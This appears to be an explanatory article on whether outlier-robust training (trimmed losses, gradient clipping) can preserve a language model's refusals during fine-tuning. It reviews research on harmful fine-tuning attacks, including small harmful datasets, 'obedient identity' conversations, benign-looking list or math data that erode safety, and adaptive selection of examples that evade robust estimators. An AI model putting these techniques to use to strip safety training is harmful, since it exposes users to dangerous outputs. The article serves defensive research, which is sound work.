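# Can outlier-robust training preserve a language model's safety during fine-tuning?

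## Fine-tuning, safety loss and robust estimators

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model a little further on a smaller dataset, usually to suit it to one job, such as answering a company's support mail or summarising contracts. Most models that people fine-tune have already gone through safety training, which teaches them to refuse requests for help with crime, weapons or abuse. Fine-tuning can undo part of this training, sometimes even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Some studies trace much of the damage to a small number of unusual training examples. If they are right, robust statistics may help. Its methods limit how far a few data points can move an estimate, so that the estimate stays close to the truth when some of the data are bad.

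### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, written together as θ. In supervised fine-tuning the developer supplies prompts paired with the answers the model ought to give. For m pairs of a prompt xᵢ and an answer aᵢ, training looks for the change Δθ that makes this sum as small as possible:

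Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | xᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Each term is the loss on one example. It is close to zero when the model assigns the answer a very high probability, and large when that probability is low.

*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages in commercial fine-tuning services. The provider first aligns the model, either by supervised fine-tuning on harmful questions paired with safe answers or by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's preferences between answers to guide training. The provider then fine-tunes the aligned model on each customer's data. Repeating the alignment after every job would be an obvious way to restore lost safety, but Huang and colleagues note that providers do not usually consider it, because it costs too much and may harm the model's performance on the customer's task.

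No term in the second stage's sum measures refusals. A change to θ that makes the customer's answers more probable therefore raises no term, even if it also makes the model more likely to explain how to build a bomb.

Training proceeds in steps, each on a batch of B examples. For every example the computer works out a per-example gradient gᵢ, a vector with one entry per parameter that gives the rate at which this example's loss changes as that parameter changes. Moving θ against gᵢ lowers the loss fastest, so the gradient amounts to the parameter change that this one example asks for. The step then averages the requests:

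θ_new = θ − η · (1/B) Σᵢ gᵢ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The optimisers in common use, such as AdamW, rescale this average using the history of earlier steps, but they start from the same average.

Every example has the same weight, 1/B, in that formula, but examples with longer gradients have a larger effect. In a batch of 64, one example whose gradient is a hundred times as long as each of the others' outweighs the other 63 combined, even if they all point the same way.

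### What fine-tuning does to refusals

The usual starting point is *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on three kinds of data. The first was harmful requests with harmful answers. The second was ten harmless-looking conversations that taught the model a new identity whose first priority was obedience. The third was ordinary instruction data from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday requests and answers. The table gives the share of harmful test requests with which each model fully complied before and after fine-tuning. An epoch is one pass through the data.

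| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting figures differ because each dataset had its own system prompt. With ten harmful examples and a batch size of ten, the Llama run took five gradient steps. The corresponding OpenAI fine-tuning job cost less than 20 cents.

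Fine-tuning on ordinary data reduced safety less than fine-tuning on the other two kinds, but the harm was unintended. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its earlier training as it learns new material, or that helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict. They also found that larger learning rates and smaller batches generally worsened the safety loss on Alpaca, and suspected that large, unstable updates were the cause. A smaller batch dilutes an extreme gradient less, so this finding fits the idea that outliers are to blame, but it fits other explanations about as well.

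Results on newer models are mixed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, five times each with different random seeds, and harmful compliance rose substantially in every case. It rose far less when they kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with Llama's own. This suggests that the loss of safety came from the content or format of the answers rather than the mechanics of training. GPT-4o-mini, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, became slightly safer, probably because OpenAI had added its own safeguards.

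Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found little damage from ordinary data in open models too. On a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1.13 and Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 1.00 on one standard set of harmful requests after fine-tuning on a cleaned version of Alpaca, compared with 4.64 and 4.59 after fine-tuning on openly harmful data. They used 1,000 examples, while Fraser and colleagues used 14,624, and the two studies also used different models and tests, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Practitioners should measure the safety loss on their own model before choosing a remedy, since there may be little to fix.

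Screening the data for harmful content is a weak safeguard. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 openly harmful requests through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 17% of them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless-looking examples evade toxicity filters altogether. Researchers have therefore looked for other signs that an example is damaging. According to the summary in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), one sign they have looked for is whether the example is a statistical outlier.

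### How researchers score safety

Safety degradation is the rise in harmful compliance after an aligned model is fine-tuned. Researchers measure it by giving the model the same set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 such requests, later known as HEx-PHI, with thirty for each of eleven uses that OpenAI's policy prohibits, from malware to tailored financial advice. GPT-4 is given the policy, the request, the answer and a marking scheme, and rates the answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The harmfulness score is the average rating, and the percentages in the table above are the share of answers rated 5.

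Many papers instead report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that the model answered unsafely, according to a judge. The judge may be another language model or a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", in which case any answer without one of the phrases counts as a success. When both methods were applied to the same answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo after one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, the phrase list counted 44.6% as harmful, while GPT-4 gave 31.8% its highest harmfulness score. Phrase lists can also miss harmful answers. One answer gave instructions for attacking a website but was counted as a refusal because it added that such attacks are illegal.

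GPT-4 is a better judge, though not a perfect one. Four of the researchers marked 400 answers by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with GPT-4 was 0.54 when using all five marks and 0.79 when answers were classed only as harmful or harmless. Randomness in training adds further noise. In the worst case Fraser and colleagues found, changing only the random seed moved the harmful compliance rate from 0.73 to 0.82. A five-point drop in ASR in a single run is therefore weak evidence that a new training procedure works.

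Evaluations also need to measure utility, meaning performance on the downstream task and on tests of general ability, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score and be useless. Good task performance doesn't show that a model is still safe. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned Llama-2 model to classify the sentiment of sentences, with a growing share of harmful examples mixed in. Harmful output rose with that share, while accuracy on the task hardly changed.

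### Estimates that withstand bad data

The numbers 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 100 have a mean of about 18.2, which is not close to any of them. Their median is 2. A trimmed mean that drops the lowest and highest values is also 2. If the 100 becomes 1,000, the mean rises to about 168, while the other two stay at 2.

Statisticians describe this difference using influence and the breakdown point. The influence of a data point is how far the estimate moves when a little weight shifts to that point. It grows without limit for the mean, in proportion to the point's distance from the centre, but stays bounded for the median. The breakdown point is the largest contaminated fraction an estimator tolerates before its error can become arbitrarily large. The mean's breakdown point is zero because a single bad value can move it any distance. If a second 100 replaces the 3 in the example, the trimmed mean also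 fails, rising to 26.25, but the median is still 2. With three values of 100 out of six, the median rises to 51. In general, no estimator can have a breakdown point above one half, because beyond that the bad data are the majority and can't be identified from the numbers alone.

The standard model of bad data comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who proposed it in 1964. The data follow the mixture

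(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the distribution of interest, Q is anything at all, and ε is the contamination fraction. With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 training examples, about 100 come from Q. A robust estimator tries to recover some property of P, such as its mean, from the mixture, and a small ε can move its result only by a bounded amount. According to *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (2009), this model shaped the general strategy of most robust procedures, which is to find the outlying cases and reduce their weight.

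Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, compare Huber's model with the harsher strong contamination model. In Huber's model, an adversary chooses the outlier distribution Q without seeing the good data and can only add points. In the strong contamination model, the adversary inspects the whole sample before replacing up to a fraction ε of it with arbitrary points.

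Even in the milder model, if we know only that the standard deviation of P is at most σ, no method can guarantee an error in the mean below the order of σ√ε, however much data it has. For ε = 0.01, that is roughly a tenth of σ.

Robust estimation is also harder in high dimensions, and a gradient has as many dimensions as there are parameters being trained. In d dimensions, a typical draw from a standard normal distribution lies about √d from the centre, or 100 when d = 10,000. Suppose that one point in a hundred is bad, and that all the bad points lie 100 from the centre in the same direction. None of them is unusually far out, but together they shift the mean by 1, and collecting more data does not reduce the shift. Extreme outliers are easy to prune, but the rest can move the mean a long way without any of them standing out, which Diakonikolas and Kane regard as the central obstacle in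 the field.

It also matters which outliers are removed. Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, distinguish junk, such as storage errors or fake entries, from rare observations that matter, such as frauds or tumours. They add that a data point can be typical for one purpose and extreme for another. This may be the most important caution for fine-tuning. An example can look like ordinary customer support and still strongly weaken the model's refusals, while an odd-looking one may teach the model something the task requires without harming safety.

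### Where the estimators enter a training step

A training step computes losses, turns them into gradients and averages the gradients. A robust procedure can intervene at any of these points.

- A trimmed loss acts on the losses: it drops the examples with the highest loss, or gives them less weight.
- Per-example clipping acts on the gradients, shrinking each one that exceeds a maximum length down to that length before the average.
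- Robust aggregation changes the averaging itself, putting a median, a trimmed mean or a similar rule in place of the mean of several gradients or model updates.

On the six numbers above, dropping the largest leaves a mean of 1.8, capping every value at 3 gives a mean of 2, and the median is 2. The procedures differ more in real training, because an example's loss and the size of its gradient are different properties. In classical regression, Huber's method for fitting a line caps the effect of each residual, the gap between prediction and observation, which protects against gross errors in the outputs. But each residual is also multiplied by its input, and Lecué and Lerasle note that methods of this type fail completely when even one input is grossly wrong. By analogy, limiting an example's loss need not limit its gradient.

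All three procedures work from losses and gradients on the fine-tuning data and contain no information about what makes an answer harmful. They can therefore protect refusals only to the extent that the examples that damage refusals also have unusual losses or gradients.

### Three situations

How likely that is depends on where the data came from. Huang and colleagues use p for the share of harmful examples in a user's dataset and distinguish users who upload such examples by accident from those who do so on purpose. Datasets with no harmful examples (p = 0) are a third case, and evidence from one case does not necessarily apply to the others.

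In the most innocent case, a well-meaning user fine-tunes on ordinary data. Nobody has inserted anything, so Q at most describes whichever examples happen to be unusual. The safety loss could come from those examples or from generic drift, which is damage that ordinary examples do jointly. If the typical example pushes the model away from refusing, an estimator that recovers the typical gradient perfectly will reproduce the damage.

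A dataset may instead be mostly sound, with some harmful examples mixed in because the user could not or did not filter it. Huang and colleagues consider such accidents more common than deliberate attacks, and this case matches Huber's model most closely. Whether a robust procedure works here depends on whether the harmful share is below its breakdown point, and whether the harmful examples differ enough from the rest, in loss or in gradient, for the procedure to reduce their weight. The runs with ten and a hundred harmful examples in the table above do not belong to this case, because every example in them was harmful, so ε equals 1 and there is no clean majority to recover.

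Finally, an attacker may choose the data to do damage. In Huang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls the dataset and the provider controls the training. Robust training can only help under this division, because an attacker who holds the model's weights can train without the robust procedure. An attacker who controls only the data has no reason to submit examples that stand out. The ten identity conversations passed every moderation tool that Qi and colleagues tried, and Wang and colleagues built a dataset with no openly harmful content that made all three of their models markedly more compliant with harmful requests. Neither group was trying to get past a robust estimator. An attacker who knows the procedure can go further and pick examples that it will treat as normal, which is called adaptive selection. The question is then how much harm those examples can do together.

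## Checking whether outliers cause the damage

Robust training can preserve most of a model's safety only if unusual examples cause most of the harm. A short calculation can divide the damage from a training step between extreme and typical examples. Experiments published since 2024 give some evidence of how much each group contributes, but their results disagree, partly because their training settings differ.

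### What one training step does to safety

Let S(θ) be any smooth measure of safety, such as the average log-probability that the model gives to refusals on a set of harmful requests. Its gradient ∇S points the way in which safety rises fastest. The unsafe direction u points the opposite way and has length 1:

u = −∇S / ‖∇S‖

where ‖·‖ means the length of a vector. For a small parameter change Δθ, the change in safety is approximately

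S(θ + Δθ) − S(θ) ≈ ∇S · Δθ = −‖∇S‖ (u · Δθ)

Plain gradient descent sets Δθ = −(η/B) Σᵢ gᵢ. Write cᵢ for the cosine of the angle between u and −gᵢ, the move that lowers the loss on example i fastest. Since u · (−gᵢ) = ‖gᵢ‖ cᵢ, the result is

fall in safety ≈ (η‖∇S‖ / B) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖ cᵢ

Everything in front of the sum is the same for all examples, so an example's share of the damage depends on the length of its gradient times its cosine with the unsafe direction u. A very long gradient at right angles to u does no harm, and one with a negative cosine makes the model safer. Clipping shortens a gradient but doesn't change its cosine with u.

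Suppose a batch has 100 examples. One has a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of 0.3, so it contributes 3.0. The other 99 have length 1 and a cosine of 0.03, which is almost a right angle, but together they contribute 2.97, bringing the total to 5.97. Clipping every gradient to length 1 cuts the outlier's contribution to 0.3 and the total to 3.27, which removes 45% of the damage. Dropping the outlier removes about half. The rest comes from examples that aren't outliers, so there is no reason for a robust estimator to remove or shrink them.

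The benefit depends heavily on that small cosine, as the table shows for the same outlier.

| Cosine of each ordinary example | Ordinary examples' total | Damage removed by clipping | Damage removed by dropping the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 2.97 | 45% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 9.90 | 21% | 23% |

Generic drift corresponds to the bottom row: each example leans slightly towards the unsafe direction, and the leans add up.

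The formula covers one small step of plain gradient descent. AdamW rescales the update for each parameter, so strictly the lengths and cosines should come from the rescaled updates. Over a whole run, damage also may not be proportional to how far the parameters move. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* follows Qwen3-8B through fine-tuning on 5,000 Dolly examples. While the parameters moved the first 6 units along an unsafe direction, a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. It then dropped below 1, even though the movement had slowed. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) also describes sharp transitions rather than a smooth decline. Halving the drift might therefore preserve nearly all of a model's refusals, or it might only delay their collapse.

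### The case for outliers

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, showed that some harmless-looking examples do far more damage than others. They ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by how closely their gradients resembled those of known harmful examples and how little they resembled those of refusals, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100 from each dataset. With the top 100 from Alpaca, the ASR reached 66.5%, about the same as with 100 openly harmful examples (65.8%). It was 13.0% with 100 random Alpaca examples and 34.6% with the full dataset. With Dolly, the ASR was 53.3% for the selected examples and 8.2% for random ones.

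Many of the top-ranked examples were lists or arithmetic. To check whether the format mattered, He and colleagues rewrote the answers to 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, which raised the ASR from 13.0% to 55.5%. A hundred random maths examples gave an ASR of 56.3%. Lists and arithmetic are both ordinary in a collection of everyday instructions. He and colleagues also scaled every gradient to the same length before comparing them; without this step, the ranking favoured short answers. Their top examples are therefore extreme in gradient direction but may have gradients of ordinary length, which clipping would not change.

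They also compared the gradients of the selected data with those of harmful examples. The cosine was 0.05 for lists and averaged about −0.04 for random selections. If the harmful gradient were a good proxy for the unsafe direction, training on random data should have made the model slightly safer, but the ASR rose from zero to 13.0%. Either the harmful gradient is a poor proxy or the first-order sum soon stops being accurate during training.

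In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for outliers by gradient length. They began with self-influence, which estimates how much a training step on an example lowers the loss on that same example. By the approximation used above, a step on example z lowers the loss on another example z′ by about η g(z′) · g(z). Setting z′ = z gives η‖g(z)‖², the learning rate times the squared gradient length, so ranking examples by self-influence puts them in the same order as a clipping rule would.

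That ranking strongly favored short answers, with more than 90% of the top examples having exceptionally short ones, often a name or a single word. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) offers a likely reason: the first tokens of an answer tend to have the largest gradients, and a short answer has few later tokens to dilute them. Training on these examples made the model more harmful, but also taught it to reply in a word or two. On a general conversation test, the model trained on the top Dolly examples scored 1.58, compared with 2.91 after training on random ones.

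Guan and colleagues found that very short answers were damaging even without selecting for gradient length. Training on random examples with answers of fewer than four tokens produced a high harmfulness score, though they tested only requests about illegal activity. They then adjusted their ranking to favour longer answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmfulness score of 3.47 after training on 100 Alpaca examples from the adjusted ranking, compared with 1.13 after 100 random examples, 1.38 after the full dataset and 1.18 with no fine-tuning.

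This is the best-known result supporting the outlier explanation, and the contrast on this model is very large. But the 3.47 figure is for a score that combines gradient length with answer length. Clipping acts on gradient length alone and would most affect the short answers that Guan and colleagues were trying to avoid.

Guan and colleagues also made a more realistic dataset by mixing selected examples into 2,000 Dolly examples at a rate of 1%. Harmfulness rose well above the level for purely random data, and small batches made it worse. The damaging examples are a small minority here, as in Huber's model, so a robust estimator is most likely to work in this setting. They tried several defences, but not clipping or trimming.

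The batch-size effect may have a cause other than outliers. When He and colleagues trained on 100 selected maths problems, batches of 10 and 20 did much more harm than batches of 50, even though no batch contained ordinary examples to dilute the selected ones. For a fixed number of epochs, smaller batches mean more steps, and that alone could explain both findings.

### The case for generic drift

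In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples that should do the least damage according to two rankings. One ranking used the cosine similarity between each example's gradient and that of a harmful dataset, and the other used the adjusted score from Guan and colleagues. They also tested versions of the model with extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table gives the ASR.

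| Starting model | Before fine-tuning | 100 random examples | Lowest 100 by harmful-gradient cosine | Lowest 100 by adjusted self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| Extra safety training, 256 examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| Extra safety training, about 10,000 examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

This is the nearest published test of extreme trimming. Alpaca has about 50,000 examples, so keeping 100 removes more than 99% of them, including everything near the top of the ranking. If a few extreme examples caused the damage, this should have almost eliminated it. On the standard model, selecting by the harmful-gradient ranking avoided only about a third of the rise in ASR, and selecting by the adjusted self-influence ranking avoided about a seventh. On the model with the most safety training, the 100 examples with the lowest self-influence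 scores did more damage than random ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflicting gradients affect how severe the damage is, but that ordinary drift is enough to cause it.

Guo and colleagues argue that refusals depend on a few sensitive directions in parameter space. In each part of the network, they measured how strongly the output probabilities react to small parameter changes. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the combined sensitivity of the top 64 directions for refusals, and 27% for science questions. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, the peak sensitivity in one component of the last layer rose 11-fold for refusals and by about a fifth for science questions. Copying the aligned model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 97% of its preference for refusing. The fine-tuned model evidently still recognises harmful requests, but its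 last stage now makes complying more likely than refusing. Many ordinary examples that each change the parameters slightly in the same direction could plausibly cause this, although Guo and colleagues did not measure each example's effect.

There are several reasons to treat these results cautiously. The most serious is that He and colleagues had already found the harmful-gradient ranking unreliable. When they ranked Alpaca by similarity to harmful gradients alone, the lowest 100 examples gave an ASR of 53.1%, higher than the 46.6% from the top 100. When they added the comparison with refusals, the lowest 100 gave 3.8%, well below the random figure. The 52.7% in the table may therefore mean only that the ranking failed to find the safe examples.

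The adjusted self-influence score rises with answer length as well as gradient length, so the bottom of its ranking probably contains many short answers, which can themselves cause damage. Guo and colleagues do not report the answer lengths in their subsets, which would be the first thing to check. The lowest-scoring 100 of 50,000 examples are also not typical. Real trimming removes the top of a ranking and keeps the middle, which may behave differently from the extreme bottom.

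They also used only two random seeds. Elsewhere in the paper, fine-tuning the same three models on 100 Alpaca examples gives ASRs of 75.4%, 85.7% and 59.6%, which differ from the random column above by up to four points. The drops of 20 to 30 points in the table are probably real, but the seven-point increase in the last row is smaller than the largest difference between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found, so it may be noise.

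Guo and colleagues also used a higher learning rate, training all the parameters at 5 × 10⁻⁵, whereas Guan and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for several models of similar size and age. Training on a hundred examples at the higher rate lowered Llama-3.1's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0. That is a lot of general damage for 25 gradient steps, and a model in that state may have lost its refusals along with many other abilities. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for reading safety and capability results together for similar reasons. But general damage can't fully explain the loss of safety, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost fewer than five points on MMLU under the same treatment and its ASR still rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

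Guo and colleagues also compared ordinary fine-tuning with two methods that restrict how fine-tuning changes the model. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, which confines the update to relatively few directions. Adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM) steers training towards parameter values where small changes do not raise the loss much. The table shows the ASR of the standard models after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

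| Training method | Llama-3.1, 100 examples | Llama-3.1, 5,000 examples | Qwen2.5, 100 examples | Qwen2.5, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 75.4% | 71.2% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 32.7% | 60.3% |

Fine-tuning with LoRA on 100 ordinary examples did not harm either standard model, although the ASR reached 24.5% on the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples. The protection weakened as the data grew, as one would expect if many small changes accumulate. Neither method singles out unusual examples, so LoRA's success at 100 examples suggests that a robust estimator may appear to have dealt with outliers when it has only made the model change less.

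The choice of model matters at least as much. He and colleagues, Guan and colleagues and Guo and colleagues all fine-tuned on 100 random Alpaca examples for five epochs, with the same learning rate and batch size. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this gave an ASR of 13.0% in one study and no increase in the harmfulness score in another, while on Llama-3.1 it gave an ASR of 76.2%. The studies used different test requests and judges, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Outliers look most important on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model that ordinary data hardly harm. On Llama-3-8B, He and colleagues found a smaller contrast between their selected examples and random data, at 57.0% against 25.9%, though they had chosen the examples using Llama-2.

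### Removing the riskiest examples

Training on 100 chosen examples shows what those examples can do by themselves, but not how much of the damage in a normal run comes from them. Measuring that requires removing the examples, training on everything else and seeing how much damage is left.

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with 10,000 examples at a time. It scored each example by how far its answer shifts the model's internal activations towards those that accompany compliance with harmful requests, then removed the top fifth. When Llama-3.1 was fine-tuned on Alpaca, this lowered the ASR on one test set from 61.8% to 32.5%, compared with 11.0% before fine-tuning. Removing a fifth chosen by a weaker ranking lowered it only to 58.3%, so the benefit did not come from having less data. Across three models and two datasets, removing the riskiest fifth eliminated between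 29% and 86% of the rise in ASR from fine-tuning on that test.

The damage is therefore somewhat concentrated, but a fifth of the data is a large group to call outliers, and in most cases much of the harm remained without that fifth. Zhang and colleagues attribute the growing compliance to the cumulative effect of all the training examples. This makes sense for instruction data, where nearly every example shows a request followed by a helpful answer.

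Results from the 1,000 lowest-risk examples are evidence against the stronger claim that any ordinary data will do damage. Training Llama-3.1 on the lowest-risk Alpaca examples lowered its ASR from 11.0% to 0.8%, while training on 1,000 random examples raised it to 26.3%. In Dolly, however, the low-risk examples were mostly classification, extraction and questions about a supplied text, while brainstorming and open questions were much more common among the high-risk examples. A company that wants a brainstorming assistant therefore can't avoid the damage by switching to classification data.

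High-risk answers in Dolly were also longer than low-risk ones, whereas self-influence is biased toward short answers. A rule that shrinks the largest gradients would therefore mainly affect short answers and could leave the high-risk ones unchanged.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* directly compares size and direction. It divides the examples into five bands of 1,000, from highest-scoring to lowest-scoring, and trains a separate model on each. With the adjusted self-influence score, the ASR did not fall steadily from the top band to the bottom in any of the six combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3-8B on Alpaca, the ASR was 2.9% for the top band and 25.8% for the bottom band. A score based on the direction of each example's update put the bands in the right order in 10 of 12 tests. When the researchers left out the step that removes differences in size, the gap between the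 top and bottom bands for Qwen3-8B on Dolly shrank from 69 points to 13.

Even with the better score, bands below the top one also caused damage. For Llama-3.1 on Dolly, the five bands gave 79.8%, 57.3%, 37.5%, 5.3% and 4.7%. This looks more like a gradual decline across the bands than damage from a few bad examples in a harmless majority. Gradient size also seems to be a poor guide to which ordinary examples do harm, which is a particular problem for clipping because it relies on gradient size.

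### Outliers relative to which data

An example is an outlier only relative to other data, and the experiments above compare examples with different data. The 100 examples that Guan and colleagues selected are unusual within Alpaca, which has about 50,000. But when those 100 are the whole training set, an estimator that uses only that set can't flag them as outliers, because it has no other data to compare them with.

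The examples and their gradients at the start of training are the same in the 1% mixture as in the all-outlier experiments, but in the mixture the other 99% of the data provides a standard of comparison. The all-outlier experiments therefore measure how dangerous the examples are but do not test robust training.

This problem also arises without an attacker. When He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions, the ASR rose to 41.0%, three times the figure for random Alpaca examples. Maths problems are unusual among general instruction data, but they make up the entire dataset for a company building a maths tutor. Most commercial fine-tuning is similarly narrow, so examples that would stand out in Alpaca may be typical of the data being used.

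A practitioner can set the clipping threshold using an outside reference, such as gradients on a trusted general dataset. That threshold would clip long gradients even if every example in the new dataset had one. But if clipping shortened them all to the same length, they would still share a direction, and the effect would be much like lowering the learning rate. Distinguishing a harmful shared direction from a useful one requires information about safety, which the fine-tuning data do not provide.

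### A diagnostic to run before choosing a method

The published results vary too much between models and training settings to show whether outliers will cause the damage in a new project. The following checks require several training runs, but a small model or a sample of the data is enough for a first attempt. They use one set of harmful requests to analyse the training data and a separate set to measure the ASR.

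1. **Measure the damage.** Fine-tune in the usual way with about five random seeds, and record the ASR and general ability before and after. If the rise in ASR is no larger than the spread between seeds, stop here. If general ability falls sharply too, lower the learning rate and start again.
2. **Estimate each example's contribution.** Pair the analysis requests with both refusals and compliant answers, and use the difference between the two average gradients to approximate the unsafe direction. Record the length and cosine of every training example's gradient, at the start and at one or two later checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues needed 3.5 hours on one graphics processor to rank 10,000 examples with a similar gradient method.
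3. **See how concentrated the damage is.** Add up length times cosine for all the examples, then for the 1% and 5% with the longest gradients. In the worked example, the longest 1% accounted for half the total. If the longest 5% account for little more than 5%, clipping has little to work with.
4. **Remove examples and retrain.** Compare three runs, each without 5% of the data: the examples with the longest gradients, those with the largest contributions, and a random selection. Keep the number of steps the same and use several seeds for each. Compare the answer lengths in the removed groups, and if the longest gradients belong mostly to short answers, add a run that removes random examples with answers of similar length.
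5. **Check for reduced movement.** Train on the full dataset with a lower learning rate, chosen so that the parameters end up about as far from the start as they did without the longest gradients.

For a trimmed loss, the fourth check should also include a run without the highest-loss examples.

Robust training is worth trying if removing the examples with the longest gradients or highest losses lowers the ASR clearly more than both random removal and the lower learning rate. If only removing the examples with the largest contributions helps, some examples are damaging but do not look unusual, and finding them will require a safety reference. If the lower learning rate works just as well, it is the simpler remedy. If the ASR stays high whichever examples are removed, the likely cause is generic drift, and restricting the update or mixing in safety examples is more likely to help than any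 robust estimator.

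## Trimming or down-weighting high-loss examples

A trimmed loss drops the training examples with the highest loss. This might protect refusals, because an aligned model gives harmful answers a low probability and therefore a high loss. No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned an aligned model with a plain trimmed loss and then measured harmful compliance. The closest evidence comes from FLOW and Antibody, two methods that give high-loss examples less weight. FLOW has been tested on general abilities but not on safety. Antibody does have safety results, but it also uses information about refusals.

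### How trimming works

Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on example i, n the number of examples and α the share to drop. The trimmed loss estimator chooses the parameters θ and a set of examples S together, so as to minimise

Σ_{i∈S} ℓᵢ(θ), where S contains (1 − α)n examples

For linear regression with squared errors, this method is least trimmed squares, which Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1984. In large samples its breakdown point is one half, the highest possible. Finding the exact minimum is hard even for linear regression, because there are so many possible sets of examples.

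Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, approximate it by repeating two steps:

1. Compute every example's loss under the current model, and keep the (1 − α)n examples with the lowest.
2. Train on those examples only.

The method relies on their observation that, early in training, models fit clean examples better than bad ones. For linear regression they also prove a guarantee. It assumes that the bad examples have wrong outputs but sound inputs, that the clean share is above some threshold, and that α is larger than the contamination fraction. There must also be enough data, and the inputs must be varied enough for any large subset to determine the answer. If θ* is the true solution and θₜ the estimate after t rounds, then with high probability

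‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖ ≤ ½ ‖θₜ − θ*‖ + an error due to noise in the outputs

Each round therefore halves the distance to the clean solution until only the noise term matters. More data does not remove that term, but it is small when the outputs have little noise.

The guarantee does not cover neural networks, though trimming worked well on some image classifiers. In one test, Shen and Sanghavi planted watermarked images with false labels in the training data. After ordinary training, the classifier gave at least 96% of new watermarked images the attacker's label. Trimming 2% of the data cut that share to 1.3% or less. They had to stop the early rounds before the network could fit the planted images, and they reinitialized the network in every round.

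In these settings, a false label conflicts with the clean data, since a model that has learnt what birds look like will predict something else for a bird labelled "horse". But a harmful answer in a customer-support fine-tuning dataset doesn't conflict with the other examples, because one model can learn both to handle refunds and to explain how to build a bomb. The harmful answer starts with a high loss only because of the model's earlier safety training, and once fine-tuning has lowered that loss, the clean examples do little to raise it again.

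### Choices that decide what gets dropped

The most obvious choice is the trimming fraction, α. If 10% of the examples are harmful and α is 5%, at least half of the harmful examples stay in, however good the ranking. Dropping too much data can also lower accuracy. On a set of handwritten digits with 10% of the labels wrong, Shen and Sanghavi reached 92.4% accuracy without trimming, 92.7% by dropping 15% of the data, and 90.6% by dropping 25%. A practitioner who suspects accidental contamination could read a random sample of the data to estimate how much is harmful, then set α a little above that estimate.

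An example's loss can be the sum or the mean of its token losses, and the two can rank examples in opposite orders. A 400-token answer with a mean loss of 0.5 has a sum of 200, while a 10-token answer with a mean loss of 3 has a sum of 30. Trimming by the sum drops the long answer first, and trimming by the mean drops the short one first. It isn't obvious which is safer, because Guan and colleagues traced damage to very short answers, while Zhang and colleagues traced it to longer ones in *DataShield*. The mean is the more sensible default because the sum mostly reflects an answer's length.

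The losses can come from the aligned model before fine-tuning or from the current model at each step. Scoring once with the aligned model gives a fixed list of high-loss examples, which someone can read before training starts. Scoring with the current model lets difficult but useful examples back in once the model has learnt related material, but it can let harmful examples back in the same way.

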